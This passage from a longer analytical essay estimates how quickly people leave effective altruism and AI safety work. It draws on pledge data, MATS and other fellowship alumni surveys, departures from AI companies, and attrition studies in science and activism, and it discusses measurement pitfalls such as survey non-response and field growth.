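Todd estimated how fast involvement falls, which is a broader measure than dropping out. Over five years, Todd expected to lose about 10% of the 500 or so most dedicated and socially integrated members, 20% of the top 2,000, 30% of keen but less connected supporters, and 40% of pledgers with little other involvement. The equivalent annual rates are 2.1%, 4.5%, 7.1% and 10.2%. For the most engaged group, Todd suggested losses of 10% in the first five years, 7% in the next five and 15% in the twenty after that. About 71% would then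 still be involved after thirty years, and the average member would contribute for roughly 30 years of a 40-year career. Todd assumed that the movement would continue in roughly its current form, and asked readers to add the risk of a collapse separately.

A reader then pooled the five-year rates from every sample whose size was known, using a random-effects model, which estimates an average across groups whose true rates may differ. The estimated average was about 23%, with a 90% interval from 5% to 41%. Todd advised against combining groups with such different levels of engagement. The reader replied that random-effects models are designed for such differences, but agreed that the groups don't share a single true rate of 23%.

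The pledge figure is also 23%, but this is a coincidence. Converted to yearly rates, the interval runs from 1.0% to 10.6%, so between 28% and 88% of a group would remain after twelve years. This range describes the average across groups, so it is too narrow for predicting what a new group will do. Savoie's 10% group and the survey respondents both fall outside it. The model also treats the samples as independent, although some of the movement's founders probably appear in more than one.

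### Do engaged people leave less?

Todd expected people with friends and colleagues in the movement to be the least likely to leave, and the table appears to support this. When the reader who pooled the data added engagement to the model, high engagement lowered five-year dropout by 21 percentage points in one version and by 31 points (from 38% to 7%) in another.

Part of this gap comes from how dropping out is defined. Members of Savoie's 50% group could fall a whole level without counting as dropouts, whereas a similar fall took members of the 10% group below the threshold. If only complete departure counts, 13% of the 50% group dropped out against 64% of the 10% group, a gap of 51 percentage points. If any fall in commitment counts, the first figure rises to 44% and the gap shrinks to 20 points. The definition thus accounts for about three fifths of the larger gap. The remaining 20 points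 could easily be luck, because groups this small would differ by at least that much about one time in three even if commitment made no difference. The definition also matters for the retreat's staff, none of whom had dropped out, although 2 of the 14 had become less involved.

This problem affects the comparison between speakers and other attendees less, but chance alone would produce a gap as large about one time in seven. Selection probably also contributes, because organisers invite speakers who already seem committed and people with doubts seldom volunteer. Todd noticed that newcomers at the retreat were the most likely to drop out, which fits the idea that poorly matched people leave early. Comparing applicants who narrowly got a job in the movement with those who narrowly missed one could separate the effects of engagement and selection, but none of these data sets allows it.

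If engagement keeps people involved, paid work is probably a large part of the reason. By 2020, 20 of the 24 speakers worked at effective altruism organisations. Their low dropout rate may therefore last only as long as those organisations can pay them.

In 2021, CEA ran a larger check on this kind of employee, looking for 129 people who had attended an online conference the year before and said they worked for an effective altruism organisation. Automatic matching across events, surveys, donations and the movement's online forum found 70% of them. A member of CEA's staff then looked up the other 39 by hand. At least 29 were still involved, and only six seemed to have left. Six out of 129 is 4.7% in about a year (95% interval roughly 2% to 10%), close to Todd's estimate for the top 2,000 members. However, people counted as staying if they had read even one forum post while logged in.

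The same exercise shows how automatic tracking can overstate attrition. The tracking found only 56% of all 1,091 attendees. Without the manual check, someone could have reported that 30% of staff left in a year, about six times the share who had apparently left.

### What counts as a loss

Savoie called these losses "value drift", a term that annoyed some members. One critic complained that people in the movement applied it only to someone becoming less of an effective altruist, never more of one, and that belonging to a community is not a value. A donor whose values haven't changed may stop giving because they took a pay cut to work for a charity, or because they had always planned to give most of their money early. Others thought people's incentives usually change before their values do.

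Defenders replied that values are hard to measure directly. A student may sincerely say that money doesn't matter and then discover on a first low salary that it does, so researchers count donations, jobs and attendance instead. Savoie accepted a distinction between "value change" and "action change" but used one term for both because he expected the first to lead to the second over time. A commenter thought people more often act differently first and adjust their values afterwards, and concluded that a supportive environment would do more good than trying to lock in people's values. Todd avoided the argument by counting dropouts and leaving open whether they had left for good reasons.

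The reader who pooled Todd's data doubted that dropout is a good measure of drift. Effective altruists hope their ideas will spread beyond their community, so someone who leaves but keeps acting on those ideas is arguably a success.

For the supply of safety researchers, the practical test is whether someone's safety work continues. The table applies it to three hypothetical people.

| What the person does | Savoie | Todd | Community survey | Safety research |
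|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from AI safety to global poverty, equally committed | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed | Lost |
| Leaves the community but continues safety research | Stayed | Stayed | Left | Kept |
| Quits a safety job and donates 10% of income | Drifted | Stayed | Stayed | Lost |

Todd's method records no departure in any of these cases, although the field loses a researcher in two of them. It rarely counts someone who is still in the field as having left, because anyone who has stopped working on every high-impact path has also stopped working on AI safety. A dropout rate measured Todd's way among safety researchers would therefore be a minimum for the rate at which they leave the field. The survey method can overestimate or underestimate that rate.

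Whether a change of cause is a loss depends on the donor's goal. If a former AI safety researcher now works on malaria, a donor who wants to support altruism in general may be glad, but one who paid for that person's training in order to have more safety researchers in 2035 has lost the investment.

There is little evidence on how often such changes happen. In the 2022 community survey, people who prioritized long-term causes, including AI risk, were more likely to expect to stay in effective altruism (correlation 0.29). By 2024, respondents' expectations of staying barely varied with how highly they prioritized AI risk. Neither result is about staying in AI safety.

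### Pledges that people stop recording

Newer pledge data make the old 5% a year look too optimistic. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, tracked the share of people with a lifetime 10% pledge who recorded any donation in each year after signing. Whitfield fitted the curve

P(t) = 0.278 + 0.316 × 0.52^t,

where t is the number of years since the pledge. The share starts at 59% and falls towards a floor of 28%.

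| Years since pledging | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recording a donation | 59% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 30% | 29% |
| Net loss since the year before | – | 26% | 18% | 11% | 7% | 4% |

The number of recorders roughly halves over five years. A constant loss of about 14% a year would have the same effect, and Savoie's rounded 50% gives almost the same rate. But the yearly loss falls from 26% to 4%. After ten years, a constant rate would leave 24% of the original recorders, while the fitted curve leaves 47%. Whitfield had ten years of data, and nobody knows whether the floor will hold beyond that.

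These figures cover only donations that pledgers recorded, and recording is optional. Giving What We Can surveyed people who had recorded nothing in 2023. Only about 10% replied, and 28 of those 48 people had donated. If the 48 were typical of everyone surveyed, about 73% of all pledgers gave something that year. Todd had also quoted a figure of 73%, from 2018, as an estimate of the share of pledgers in the community survey who were keeping their promise. That estimate, too, relied on people who answer surveys.

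Whitfield then followed up with a sample of 50 pledgers who had not replied, by email and in some cases on LinkedIn. Six gave a figure, and all six had donated nothing to highly effective charities. Two others said they had donated but gave no amount. Assuming that none of the pledgers who didn't reply gave, Whitfield estimated that only about 40% of pledgers donated to such charities in 2023. (A later sentence in the evaluation gives 40% as the share who may not be donating, but the calculation implies 60%.) The estimate ranges from 40% to 73% depending on what one assumes about people who don't answer, and a survey of former AI safety fellows would face the same difficulty.

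Some of the missing donors may come back, since most who answered the follow-up said they meant to give in future or had lacked income that year. But those who had given up on the pledge were probably less likely to reply.

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that attrition was faster than previously estimated and that people who stay give more over time. It also found much better retention among people who had taken a temporary trial pledge before the lifetime one. This could again be selection, because a trial lets poorly matched people leave before they count as pledgers, though practice may also build a habit. A fellowship could likewise filter out people poorly matched to safety research, in which case retention will look better when measured from the end of the fellowship than from the start.

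### After the collapse of FTX

Todd observed in 2020 that effective altruism had not yet been through a major public scandal, so past dropout rates might underestimate future ones. FTX collapsed in November 2022, causing such a scandal.

In a community survey about a year later, 39% of respondents said they had become less engaged over the previous twelve months and 29% said more engaged. Far fewer had withdrawn completely, with 4% having stopped working on any of the movement's projects and 3% having stopped donating to them. Only 398 people took part, and anyone who had left in disgust was unlikely to be among them.

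By the 2024 survey, average satisfaction with the community had recovered to 7.1 out of 10, from 6.8 at the end of 2023. In 2024, 86% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, compared with 84% in 2022. Stated intentions are weak evidence of who will stay, given how confident Savoie's contacts had been before they drifted away. The number of respondents fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024, to 2,078, which could mean that many people had left or that fewer people heard about the survey.

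Data that track individuals are less alarming. Of the 2022 respondents whom the survey team could in principle identify again, about 23% reappeared in 2024. The comparable figure for 2015 to 2017, long before the scandal, was 16%. The matching methods differed, so the rise doesn't show that retention improved, but a mass departure would probably have lowered the later figure.

FTX's collapse also made departures harder to count. In the survey a year later, 31% of respondents said they had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting the movement's projects or ideas. If some of them also stop answering its surveys, Wildeford's method will count them as gone, even if they are still doing safety research.

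## How long people stay in AI safety work

Most direct evidence on how long people stay in AI safety comes from fellowships, which have lists of past participants and a reason to find out where they went. One of the biggest is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which gives fellows a mentor, a stipend and twelve weeks to do research. In autumn 2026, MATS stated on its website that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 were working in AI alignment, transparency and security.

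For about a year before that, the figure had been 80%. MATS gave it for alumni who graduated before 2025, both when advertising for new fellows in 2025 and in a June announcement (MATS 2026). The drop of five points doesn't necessarily mean that people left. If 40% of the alumni behind the newer figure graduated in 2025 and the older alumni are still at 80%, the 2025 graduates are at 67.5%, perhaps because some of them haven't found a job yet. If the 2025 graduates are instead at 80%, the older alumni have fallen to about 72%, and roughly one in ten of those who were in the field has left. MATS also changed its description of the work from "AI safety/security" to a longer list of areas, so it may have been counting slightly different jobs.

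### Why a snapshot gives no leaving rate

Both figures give the share of people who are in the field at one moment, from a group who finished at different times. To convert that share into a yearly rate, we need to know how long ago they finished. MATS began in the winter of 2021–22, so when it first published the 80% figure, those alumni had been out for between about one year and three and a half years. The table below applies the conversion formula from the first section, as if everyone had finished at the same time and gone straight into the field.

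| Share in the field | Time since the fellowship | Leaving rate | Half-life | Still present after 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 years | 11.2% a year | 6.2 years | 26% |
| 80% | 3 years | 7.4% a year | 9.3 years | 41% |
| 75% | 2 years | 14.4% a year | 4.8 years | 18% |
| 75% | 3 years | 9.6% a year | 7.2 years | 32% |

These rates are similar to the two main estimates for effective altruism, 5.2% and 13.9% a year. However, some fellows never enter the field, and the formula counts them as having joined and then left. In a follow-up of its spring 2024 extension, which gave 36 fellows a further period of supported research, MATS found that within five months 61% were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing some related work, and 17% were doing neither. If 83% of fellows enter the field and 80% of all fellows are still in it two years later, the leaving rate is 1.8% a year,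 about a sixth of the 11.2% in the table.

The difference becomes large over time. Two programmes might both report that 80% of their fellows are in the field, one because a fifth never entered and nobody else ever leaves, and the other because everyone entered and 11.2% a year have left since. Ten years after the fellowship, the first would still have 80% of its fellows in the field and the second would have 33%. People can also enter late, for example after finishing a doctorate, and each late entrant offsets one departure in the reported figure.

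A growing programme has a further problem, because its alumni are mostly recent and have had little time to leave. If the total number of alumni grows at a continuous rate g and each of them leaves the field at rate h, the share still in the field settles at

g / (g + h).

If the programme grew 40% a year (g = 0.34) and alumni left the field at a rate of 10% a year, it would report every year that 77% of all its alumni were still in the field. But only 37% of any one class would remain after ten years. If the programme then closed, the reported share would fall from 77% to 47% within five years, even though alumni were leaving no faster than before.

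MATS is growing at least that fast. Around the start of 2026 it gave its total as 446 fellows, and by August it had worked with more than 630 researchers, so MATS sensibly leaves the newest fellows out of its headline figure. MATS is also still paying many of them. In one 2025 class, 75 of the 98 fellows went on to a six-month extension. Fellows in an extension are doing safety research, but that is only weak evidence of whether an employer will want them afterwards.

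### The alumni who don't answer

MATS's older survey data show how much results can depend on people who don't reply. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who answered, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. MATS reported the combined figure of 78%.

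Those 72 people were 46% of the alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in total and 85 who said nothing. About 56 of the respondents were in alignment work. If none of the 85 were, the true share was 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all of them were, it was 141 out of 157, or 90%. In general, when a fraction r of a group responds and a share p of the respondents are still in the field, the share for the whole group lies between

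rp and rp + (1 − r).

The gap between these bounds is 1 − r, here 54 percentage points, and depends only on the response rate. The usual margin of error for 72 answers would be about ten points either way, but it covers only random sampling error, and these alumni were not a random sample because they chose whether to reply.

The true share probably lies between the two bounds. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to be in alignment work, it would be 57%. MATS later gave a figure of 80% for a larger group of alumni, but the share in this survey could have been that high only if nonrespondents were slightly more likely than respondents to be in the field. That is possible, since busy researchers ignore surveys too, but people who have moved on to other work have less reason to answer a questionnaire about AI safety.

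A correction that MATS made to the report offers weak evidence about the alumni who never responded. One of the 72 respondents was in capabilities work, and two other alumni who gave the same answer had first completed the survey in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. Survey researchers sometimes treat late respondents as a rough guide to people who never respond, and by that reasoning the alumni who didn't respond may have moved away from safety work more than those who did. MATS pointed out that several other alumni had also answered late, so adding only these two would be misleading.

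The 78% also depends on what counts as alignment work. Counting only people with a job or internship would lower it to 49%. Some alumni gave descriptions that were hard to classify. One was a postdoctoral researcher on other topics who kept thinking about alignment in their spare time. Another had been applying for years to any safety position that fitted their constraints, and had begun to doubt that it was worth continuing. A survey of current work alone would group this person with someone who had lost interest, though a suitable job offer might bring back only the applicant.

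MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies from the roughly 450 people who had been through the programme by then, a response rate of around 27%. Among the 106 respondents whose applications it could match, MATS reported that between 83% and 100% of those in every class were at an AI safety organisation. These percentages correspond to 101 of the 106 people, or 95%. Even if that figure held for everyone who replied, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 26% to 99%, depending on where the non-respondents were.

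The figure is probably not exactly right. The written summary beneath the table gives a range of "50–80%+" for what appears to be the same question. The table also lists 81% of respondents, including all 18 people in the most recent class, as being at a frontier lab, one of the few companies that build the most powerful AI systems. For both figures to be right, at least three quarters of respondents would have to be at a safety organisation and a frontier lab at once. Someone on a lab's safety team might tick both boxes, but it's hard to believe that nearly everyone did, and an error in processing the answers seems more likely. In any case, MATS (2026) advises readers of its wider analysis to treat the survey as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part.

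### Looking people up instead

Looking people up avoids the problem of low response rates. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships that could lead directly to a job. He estimated that around 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. MATS accounted for 218 of the profiles and GovAI, a fellowship in AI governance, for 118. The others came from ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBS, Tarbell and IAPS.

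Clay described this number as more a rough indication than a conclusion. He had used AI tools to extract the data, then judged by eye whether each person's job counted, without a formal definition. Several readers were surprised that the share was so high. He replied that MATS had reported a similar share, but agreed it would be odd if all nine fellowships kept people as well as MATS did. The two figures are also not independent, because a third of the profiles came from MATS.

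The sample probably overrepresents people who stayed in AI safety. It includes fellows who were still on their programmes and so were in the field by definition. It leaves out anyone who didn't list the fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who went into banking has less reason to list it than someone looking for a safety job. People on a second fellowship, about one in nine, may also have been counted as still in the field. Correcting for these biases would probably lower the 80%, though nobody knows by how much.

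According to the Longterm Wiki, an unofficial online reference, 37% of the 2022 cohort of BlueDot, an introductory AI safety course, work full-time in the field, well below the 80% for MATS. Many people take an introductory course to find out whether they want to enter the field, whereas a typical MATS fellow has already decided and has won a competitive place. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS and about 120 received offers. The gap therefore doesn't mean that BlueDot's students leave faster. A funder who multiplied BlueDot's enrolment by MATS's retention would expect about twice as many researchers as the course produces.

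### Departures from AI companies

Many fellows go on to work at the companies that build advanced AI, and departures from those companies attract far more attention than departures from non-profits. In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week. In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) called this the latest in a long line of safety exits and disbanded teams.

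Two more people resigned publicly that autumn. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. His post went viral, and public attention to the risk surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). By early October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had also quit. Robinson argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

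These cases don't give a leaving rate, because the reports don't include team sizes. Four resignations in a year would be 20% of a team of 20 but 1% of a team of 400. The cases are also unrepresentative, because newspapers cover people who leave in protest and rarely those who leave because of a long commute or a better offer. Protest may therefore be a much less common reason for leaving than the news coverage suggests.

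Many departures from a company are not losses to the field. Several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic when *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) was published in July 2026. If they do the same kind of safety research there, they have left their employer but not the field. Their departure may still matter for safety if OpenAI's systems turn out to be the dangerous ones. Robinson's case is harder to classify. Publicly arguing for stricter safeguards is arguably AI policy work, but whether it amounts to a career in the field depends on what he does next.

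Reorganisations make safety staff even harder to count. When a company merges its safety team with its research department, a researcher can keep working on the same project but no longer appear on any list of safety staff. Someone else may still be counted because they kept a safety title, even though their work has shifted towards making products.

People can also change their minds about which employers belong to the field. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described an acrimonious split between Anthropic, by then a public company worth $1 trillion, and the safety movement that helped create it. Someone who stopped counting Anthropic as a safety organisation might reclassify hundreds of its employees as having left the field, though none had changed jobs. This would heavily affect the figures for MATS alumni, since Anthropic is the first employer MATS names when listing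 where they work.

Changes in hiring may matter as much as resignations. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior roles make up a smaller share of the technical positions the company hires for. By August 2026, AI agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and hiring managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgement. If other employers make similar changes, more fellows may fail to find a first job. In a snapshot of alumni, this would look the same as a rise in the leaving rate, but better support for people already in the field would not fix it.

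### How growth makes tenure short

The only recent figure for how long people stay at one of these companies is an outside estimate. In November 2026 the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median Anthropic employee had been there for about nine months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, 2026). He inferred this from the company's youth and rapid hiring. Growth alone is enough to explain such a short median, so the figure doesn't show that Anthropic has trouble keeping its staff.

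If nobody leaves an organisation, its median tenure is the time since it was half its present size. OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 late that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, so more than half of its staff had been there for less than a year even if nobody had quit. Anthropic had 300 employees in late 2023 and about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to the company's registration filing, as cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Steady growth between those dates means doubling about every eight months, which would also be the median tenure if nobody left. If 20% of staff left each year, the median would still be about seven months. Kedrosky's estimate is therefore compatible with either excellent or poor retention.

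*Safety Research & Resources*, a page on an unofficial wiki, gives a 2025 total of about 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance and policy, and puts growth at 25% a year. The total covers organisations that explicitly call themselves AI safety organisations. 80,000 Hours, which also counts people at major AI companies and universities, gives a figure of several thousand.

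The MATS figures suggest that the narrower count misses a lot of people. If 75% of the roughly 446 MATS alumni work in the field, about 335 people came from that one fellowship. Most MATS fellows do technical research, so they would fill about half of the 600 technical positions. Either the field is considerably larger than 1,100 people or MATS counts jobs that the narrower definition excludes, and both are probably true.

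With yearly growth G and a constant leaving rate h, the median time that today's members have spent in the field so far is

ln 2 / (ln(1 + G) + h).

| Yearly growth of the field | Nobody leaves | 5.2% leave a year | 13.9% leave a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 100% | 1.0 years | 0.9 years | 0.8 years |

At 25% growth, median tenure differs by only about seven months between the low and high leaving rates. A survey asking safety researchers when they joined could therefore barely distinguish the two rates, even though nearly three times as many entrants are still in the field after twelve years at the low rate.

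Departures are also hard to see in a headcount when the field is growing. To grow from 1,100 people to 1,375 in a year, the field needs about 340 recruits at the low leaving rate and about 450 at the high one, and the two totals alone don't show which happened. At the high rate, fellowships have to pay to train the extra 110 people, and researchers have to spend time mentoring them.

AI safety is growing fast, so most people in it are new. Very few have worked in it long enough to show whether researchers tend to leave after ten years. Estimates of attrition that late in a career have to come from other professions.

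### What a cohort study would record

A proper study would begin with a list of everyone who started a fellowship, including those who dropped out, and follow them for years. The list must come first, as it did in Todd's study of the 2014 retreat, so that the sample includes people who later leave.

The researchers would write down what counts as being in the field before looking anyone up. They would need rules for unpaid independent research, a doctorate in a related subject, safety work at an AI company and a job that is only half safety work. Two people could then classify each job separately, and the share of jobs they disagree on would show how much of any result comes from judgement. Clay's figure lacks such a check.

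The study would record when each person first worked in the field, every later change of employer or role, how much of their time goes to safety, and, if they stop, when and why. It would keep following people who leave, because some return. It would also record which people it could not find, and publish bounds like those for the 2024 survey alongside its best estimate. Public profiles can supply many of the dates, but interviews are needed to learn why people left and whether those who stayed were exhausted.

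With entry and exit dates, researchers can calculate the leaving rate by dividing the number of exits by the total years of work observed. If 120 people work a combined 300 years during the study and 24 of them leave, the rate is 24 / 300, or 8% a year. Someone who joined six months ago adds half a year to the total and does not count as a success or a failure, so people who joined at different times can be analyzed together. Calculating the rate separately for each year after entry would show whether it falls with time, as it does in ordinary jobs.

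A study of what a fellowship contributes would also need to include people who did not attend. In summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list. Those who never got a place were nearly good enough to be admitted and had shown the same interest. If 60% of them were in AI safety three years later, compared with 75% of the fellows, the fellowship could account for at most a modest part of its alumni's careers. The comparison would be imperfect because mentors presumably ranked the stronger applicants higher.

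Part of this work could start now. Clay listed the share of alumni still in the field one, two and three years after a fellowship as an open question that his data could answer fairly easily. LinkedIn profiles usually give the start and end dates of each job, so they already contain much of the history, but only for people who keep them up to date.

A single MATS class would be enough to distinguish a departure rate of 5.2% a year from one of 13.9%, if every fellow were tracked for three years. If 120 fellows from the class all entered the field, about 17 would leave within three years at the lower rate and about 41 at the higher rate. Chance would usually move either number by only four or five people.

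## Career lengths in science and activism

Records of careers in science and activism go back much further than those in AI safety, so they can show what happens to people ten or twenty years after joining a field. University researchers do similar work to AI safety researchers, and activists have similar motives, though neither group is a close match.

### Publishing careers since the 1960s

Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh (2018), in *Changing demographics of scientific careers*, used half a century of publication records to measure how long scientists stay in astronomy, ecology and robotics. Half of those who entered these fields in the 1960s had left after 35 years, compared with only five years for entrants in the 2010s. If people leave at a constant rate, annual attrition rose from 2.0% to 13.9%, which happens to match the rate among Savoie's contacts. Over the same period, the share of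 scientists who spent their whole career as supporting authors and never led a paper rose from 25% to 60%. The number of doctorates universities awarded had grown faster than the number of academic posts.

A profession's leaving rate can therefore change a great deal within a few decades, and AI safety's could too. But part of this rise may come from how Milojević and colleagues measured it. Sidelmann and Grimstrup (2025), in *Competition and survival in modern academia*, object that they looked only at each field's principal journals, although the number of journals has grown. A scientist who switched to a newer journal would seem to have left. Sidelmann and Grimstrup instead collected the full publication records of 30,149 authors who started in theoretical high-energy physics. Nearly all who began before the 1980s were still publishing more than a decade later, compared with 50% or less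 by the 2010s. So careers did get shorter, though perhaps not as short as five years.

In full publication records, a string theorist who moves to another subject and keeps publishing still counts as a survivor, just as someone who moves from AI safety to global poverty does under Todd's method. The principal-journal method is closer to measuring field exit, but it also counts some people who stayed as having left.

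The largest study, *Quantifying attrition in science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024), followed scientists in the 38 mostly rich countries of the OECD, across 16 disciplines in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine. It covered 142,776 people who first published in 2000 and 232,843 who first published in 2010, all with at least two papers. Kwiek and Szymula dated each exit to the year after a person's last paper, and checked for publications up to 2022.

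With Kwiek and Szymula's figures for men and women combined, 30% of the 2000 cohort had stopped publishing after five years and 48% after ten. The 2010 cohort left faster, with 36% gone after five years and 58% after nine, the last year with usable data. Women in the 2000 cohort were more likely than men to have left within ten years (51% against 46%), but in the 2010 cohort the gap was only one percentage point after nine years. Differences between countries were larger. Among women in medicine who started in 2000, 72% of those in Portugal were still publishing after ten years, compared with 42% in Germany. Kwiek and Szymula don't explain this gap, but the way each country organises medical careers probably matters, since German doctors are unlikely to care so much less about research.

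Studies disagree about whether a scientist's early record reliably predicts who will stay. Milojević and colleagues found that early productivity was associated with longer careers, but that none of early productivity, citations or collaboration could reliably predict who would survive. Georgia Tech's *Study Finds Dramatic Growth in Numbers of “Supporting Scientists” on Research Teams* reports that the number of papers in the first five years was linked to survival among lead authors, while nothing seemed to predict it among supporting authors. Sidelmann and Grimstrup, however, found that early productivity and collaboration became reliable predictors as competition increased. A fellowship that selects for early output might therefore retain people somewhat better, but it would still lose many of its most promising ones.

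Scientists whose work crosses disciplines may be especially likely to have short research careers. Berkes and colleagues studied 154,021 people with biomedical doctorates and found that half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing after about eight years, while it took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop. AI safety draws on computer science, philosophy and policy, and researchers who combine these fields may struggle to find a university department that wants to hire them.

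### People who stop publishing but not researching

All these studies treat the end of a publication record as the end of a career, so someone who joins a company and does secret research there counts as having left science. Walsh, a co-author of the three-field study, said the study could not show where people went, and mentioned teaching, research administration and industrial research as possibilities.

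*A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience* suggests how many active researchers a study of publications could miss. Of 781 people with neuroscience doctorates who still worked in science, 396 held research-focused academic jobs and 134 did research outside universities. If none of those 134 published, a study of publications would miss a quarter of the active researchers. The true share is probably smaller because some companies publish. A better method is to look up people's jobs, as *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* did for 2,284 researchers who had trained at a European molecular biology laboratory. Counting journal papers would be a particularly poor method for AI safety, where a lot of research takes place inside companies or appears only on blogs.

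Breaks in publishing also make recent careers look shorter than they are. *Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients* gives the example of a scholar who earns a doctorate in 1990, publishes in 1995 and does not publish again until 2017. Anyone who checked before 2017 would record a career of five years instead of 27. Delays in publication make careers look longer, since a student who quits this summer may still have a paper come out next year.

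### The shape of the curves

Kwiek and Szymula's yearly counts allow a test of the constant leaving rate used earlier. Applying the conversion formula to each cohort's losses after five years gives the constant rates in the table below, 7.1% a year for the 2000 cohort and 9.1% for the 2010 cohort.

| Years since first paper | 2000 cohort, still publishing | Constant 7.1% | 2010 cohort, still publishing | Constant 9.1% |
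|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 93% | 95% | 91% |
| 3 | 81% | 81% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% | 64% | 64% |
| 9 | 55% | 53% | 42% | 44% |
| 15 | 41% | 34% | – | – |
| 19 | 32% | 26% | – | – |

In the 2000 cohort, the share of remaining scientists who left each year peaked at 8.0% in year three and fell to 4.7% by year eleven. This decline was much less steep than among Giving What We Can's pledgers, and less steep than Todd guessed for effective altruism. The scientists' leaving rate in years five to ten was 83% of their rate in the first five years, while Todd guessed 50% to 75%.

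Modellers who want a falling rate can use the Weibull curve, which Ord describes as the standard second-simplest model in survival analysis, after the constant rate:

S(t) = e^(−(t/τ)^k).

Here τ sets the timescale and k sets the shape. The leaving rate is constant when k = 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. A curve with k = 0.83 and τ = 17 years matches the 2000 cohort at five and fifteen years, and predicts that 53% remain at ten years, close to the true share of 52%. It fits less well at one year, when it predicts that 91% remain.

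Later entrants probably faced a longer period of high risk. The 2010 cohort's recorded yearly loss was 9.6% in year three and 10.7% in year nine. The second figure may be too high because year nine was 2019, when people on a long break from publishing are easily mistaken for leavers. The 2000 cohort's recorded loss also rose towards that date, from 4.8% in 2015 to 7.2% in 2019. If that whole rise is an error, and the error is as large in the 2010 cohort, the 2010 cohort's true loss in year nine was about 8.2%. Its leaving rate would then have fallen by around 15% since year three, compared with a third for the 2000 cohort over the same career stage. The error could be larger for later entrants, though, because more of them publish only once every few years.

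These curves miss the earliest departures, however, because the sample includes only people who published at least twice. *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (Knödlseder, 2026) includes one-time authors. On average, 28% of the people who publish on astronomy in a given year are doing so for the first time, and 14% never publish in any other year, so about half of new authors publish in only one year. Many of them never planned a career in astronomy, since the count includes students, engineers, amateurs and visitors from other fields.

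If half of all entrants leave after one paper and the rest follow the 2000 cohort, 35% remain after five years and 26% after ten. A constant exit rate fitted to the five-year figure would be 21% a year and would leave only 12% after ten. How well a constant rate fits therefore depends heavily on the career stage at which counting begins. Students who have just enrolled in an introductory AI safety course probably resemble new authors as a whole, while people who have finished a competitive fellowship and found a job are more like scientists with two papers.

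### Activists and advocates

Nearly 1,000 volunteers went to Mississippi in the summer of 1964 to register voters and draw national attention to the segregated South (Facing South, *'It was the most important thing I ever did'*, 2014). The sociologist Doug McAdam later traced people who had applied to this project, known as Freedom Summer, and completed the follow-up in 1986 (Hamilton College, *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach for America*). He compared volunteers with people who had signed up but decided at the last minute not to go (Solidarities, *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*). Both groups had wanted to take part, so the comparison removes some of the effect of selection, but not all of it, because people who backed out may have been less committed or more afraid. Following up a fellowship's waiting list would be a cleaner test, because the organisers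 decide who gets a place.

McAdam concluded that Freedom Summer radicalised the volunteers, who later played an important part in other protest movements, partly because of their social ties. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he wrote that the summer "laid the groundwork for a nationwide activist network". His article *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989) challenged the popular belief that 1960s activists had sold out, which did not fit earlier studies of former activists.

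Few volunteer programmes seem to have such lasting effects. McAdam also followed everyone Teach For America accepted in its third to eighth years. The programme places graduates as teachers in poor areas. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Civic Impact of Youth Volunteerism*, he came to believe that the great majority of volunteering experiences have little impact on later civic life. A few weeks of AI safety training may likewise do little to change most people's commitment. Neither of McAdam's studies gives a yearly leaving rate, because a single follow-up after many years can't show when people left or whether some had come back.

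Faunalytics' *The State Of Animal Advocacy In The U.S. & Canada* (2020) surveyed 161 current and former animal advocates, 108 of them in paid roles. They had spent a median of 2.3 years with each organisation. If that were a typical length of stay, about 30% would leave their organisation each year. Although 85% had left at least one role, only 11% had left the movement. The survey recruited people through other advocates, so it probably missed many who had lost touch, but the gap is so large that leaving the field must be far less common than leaving an employer.

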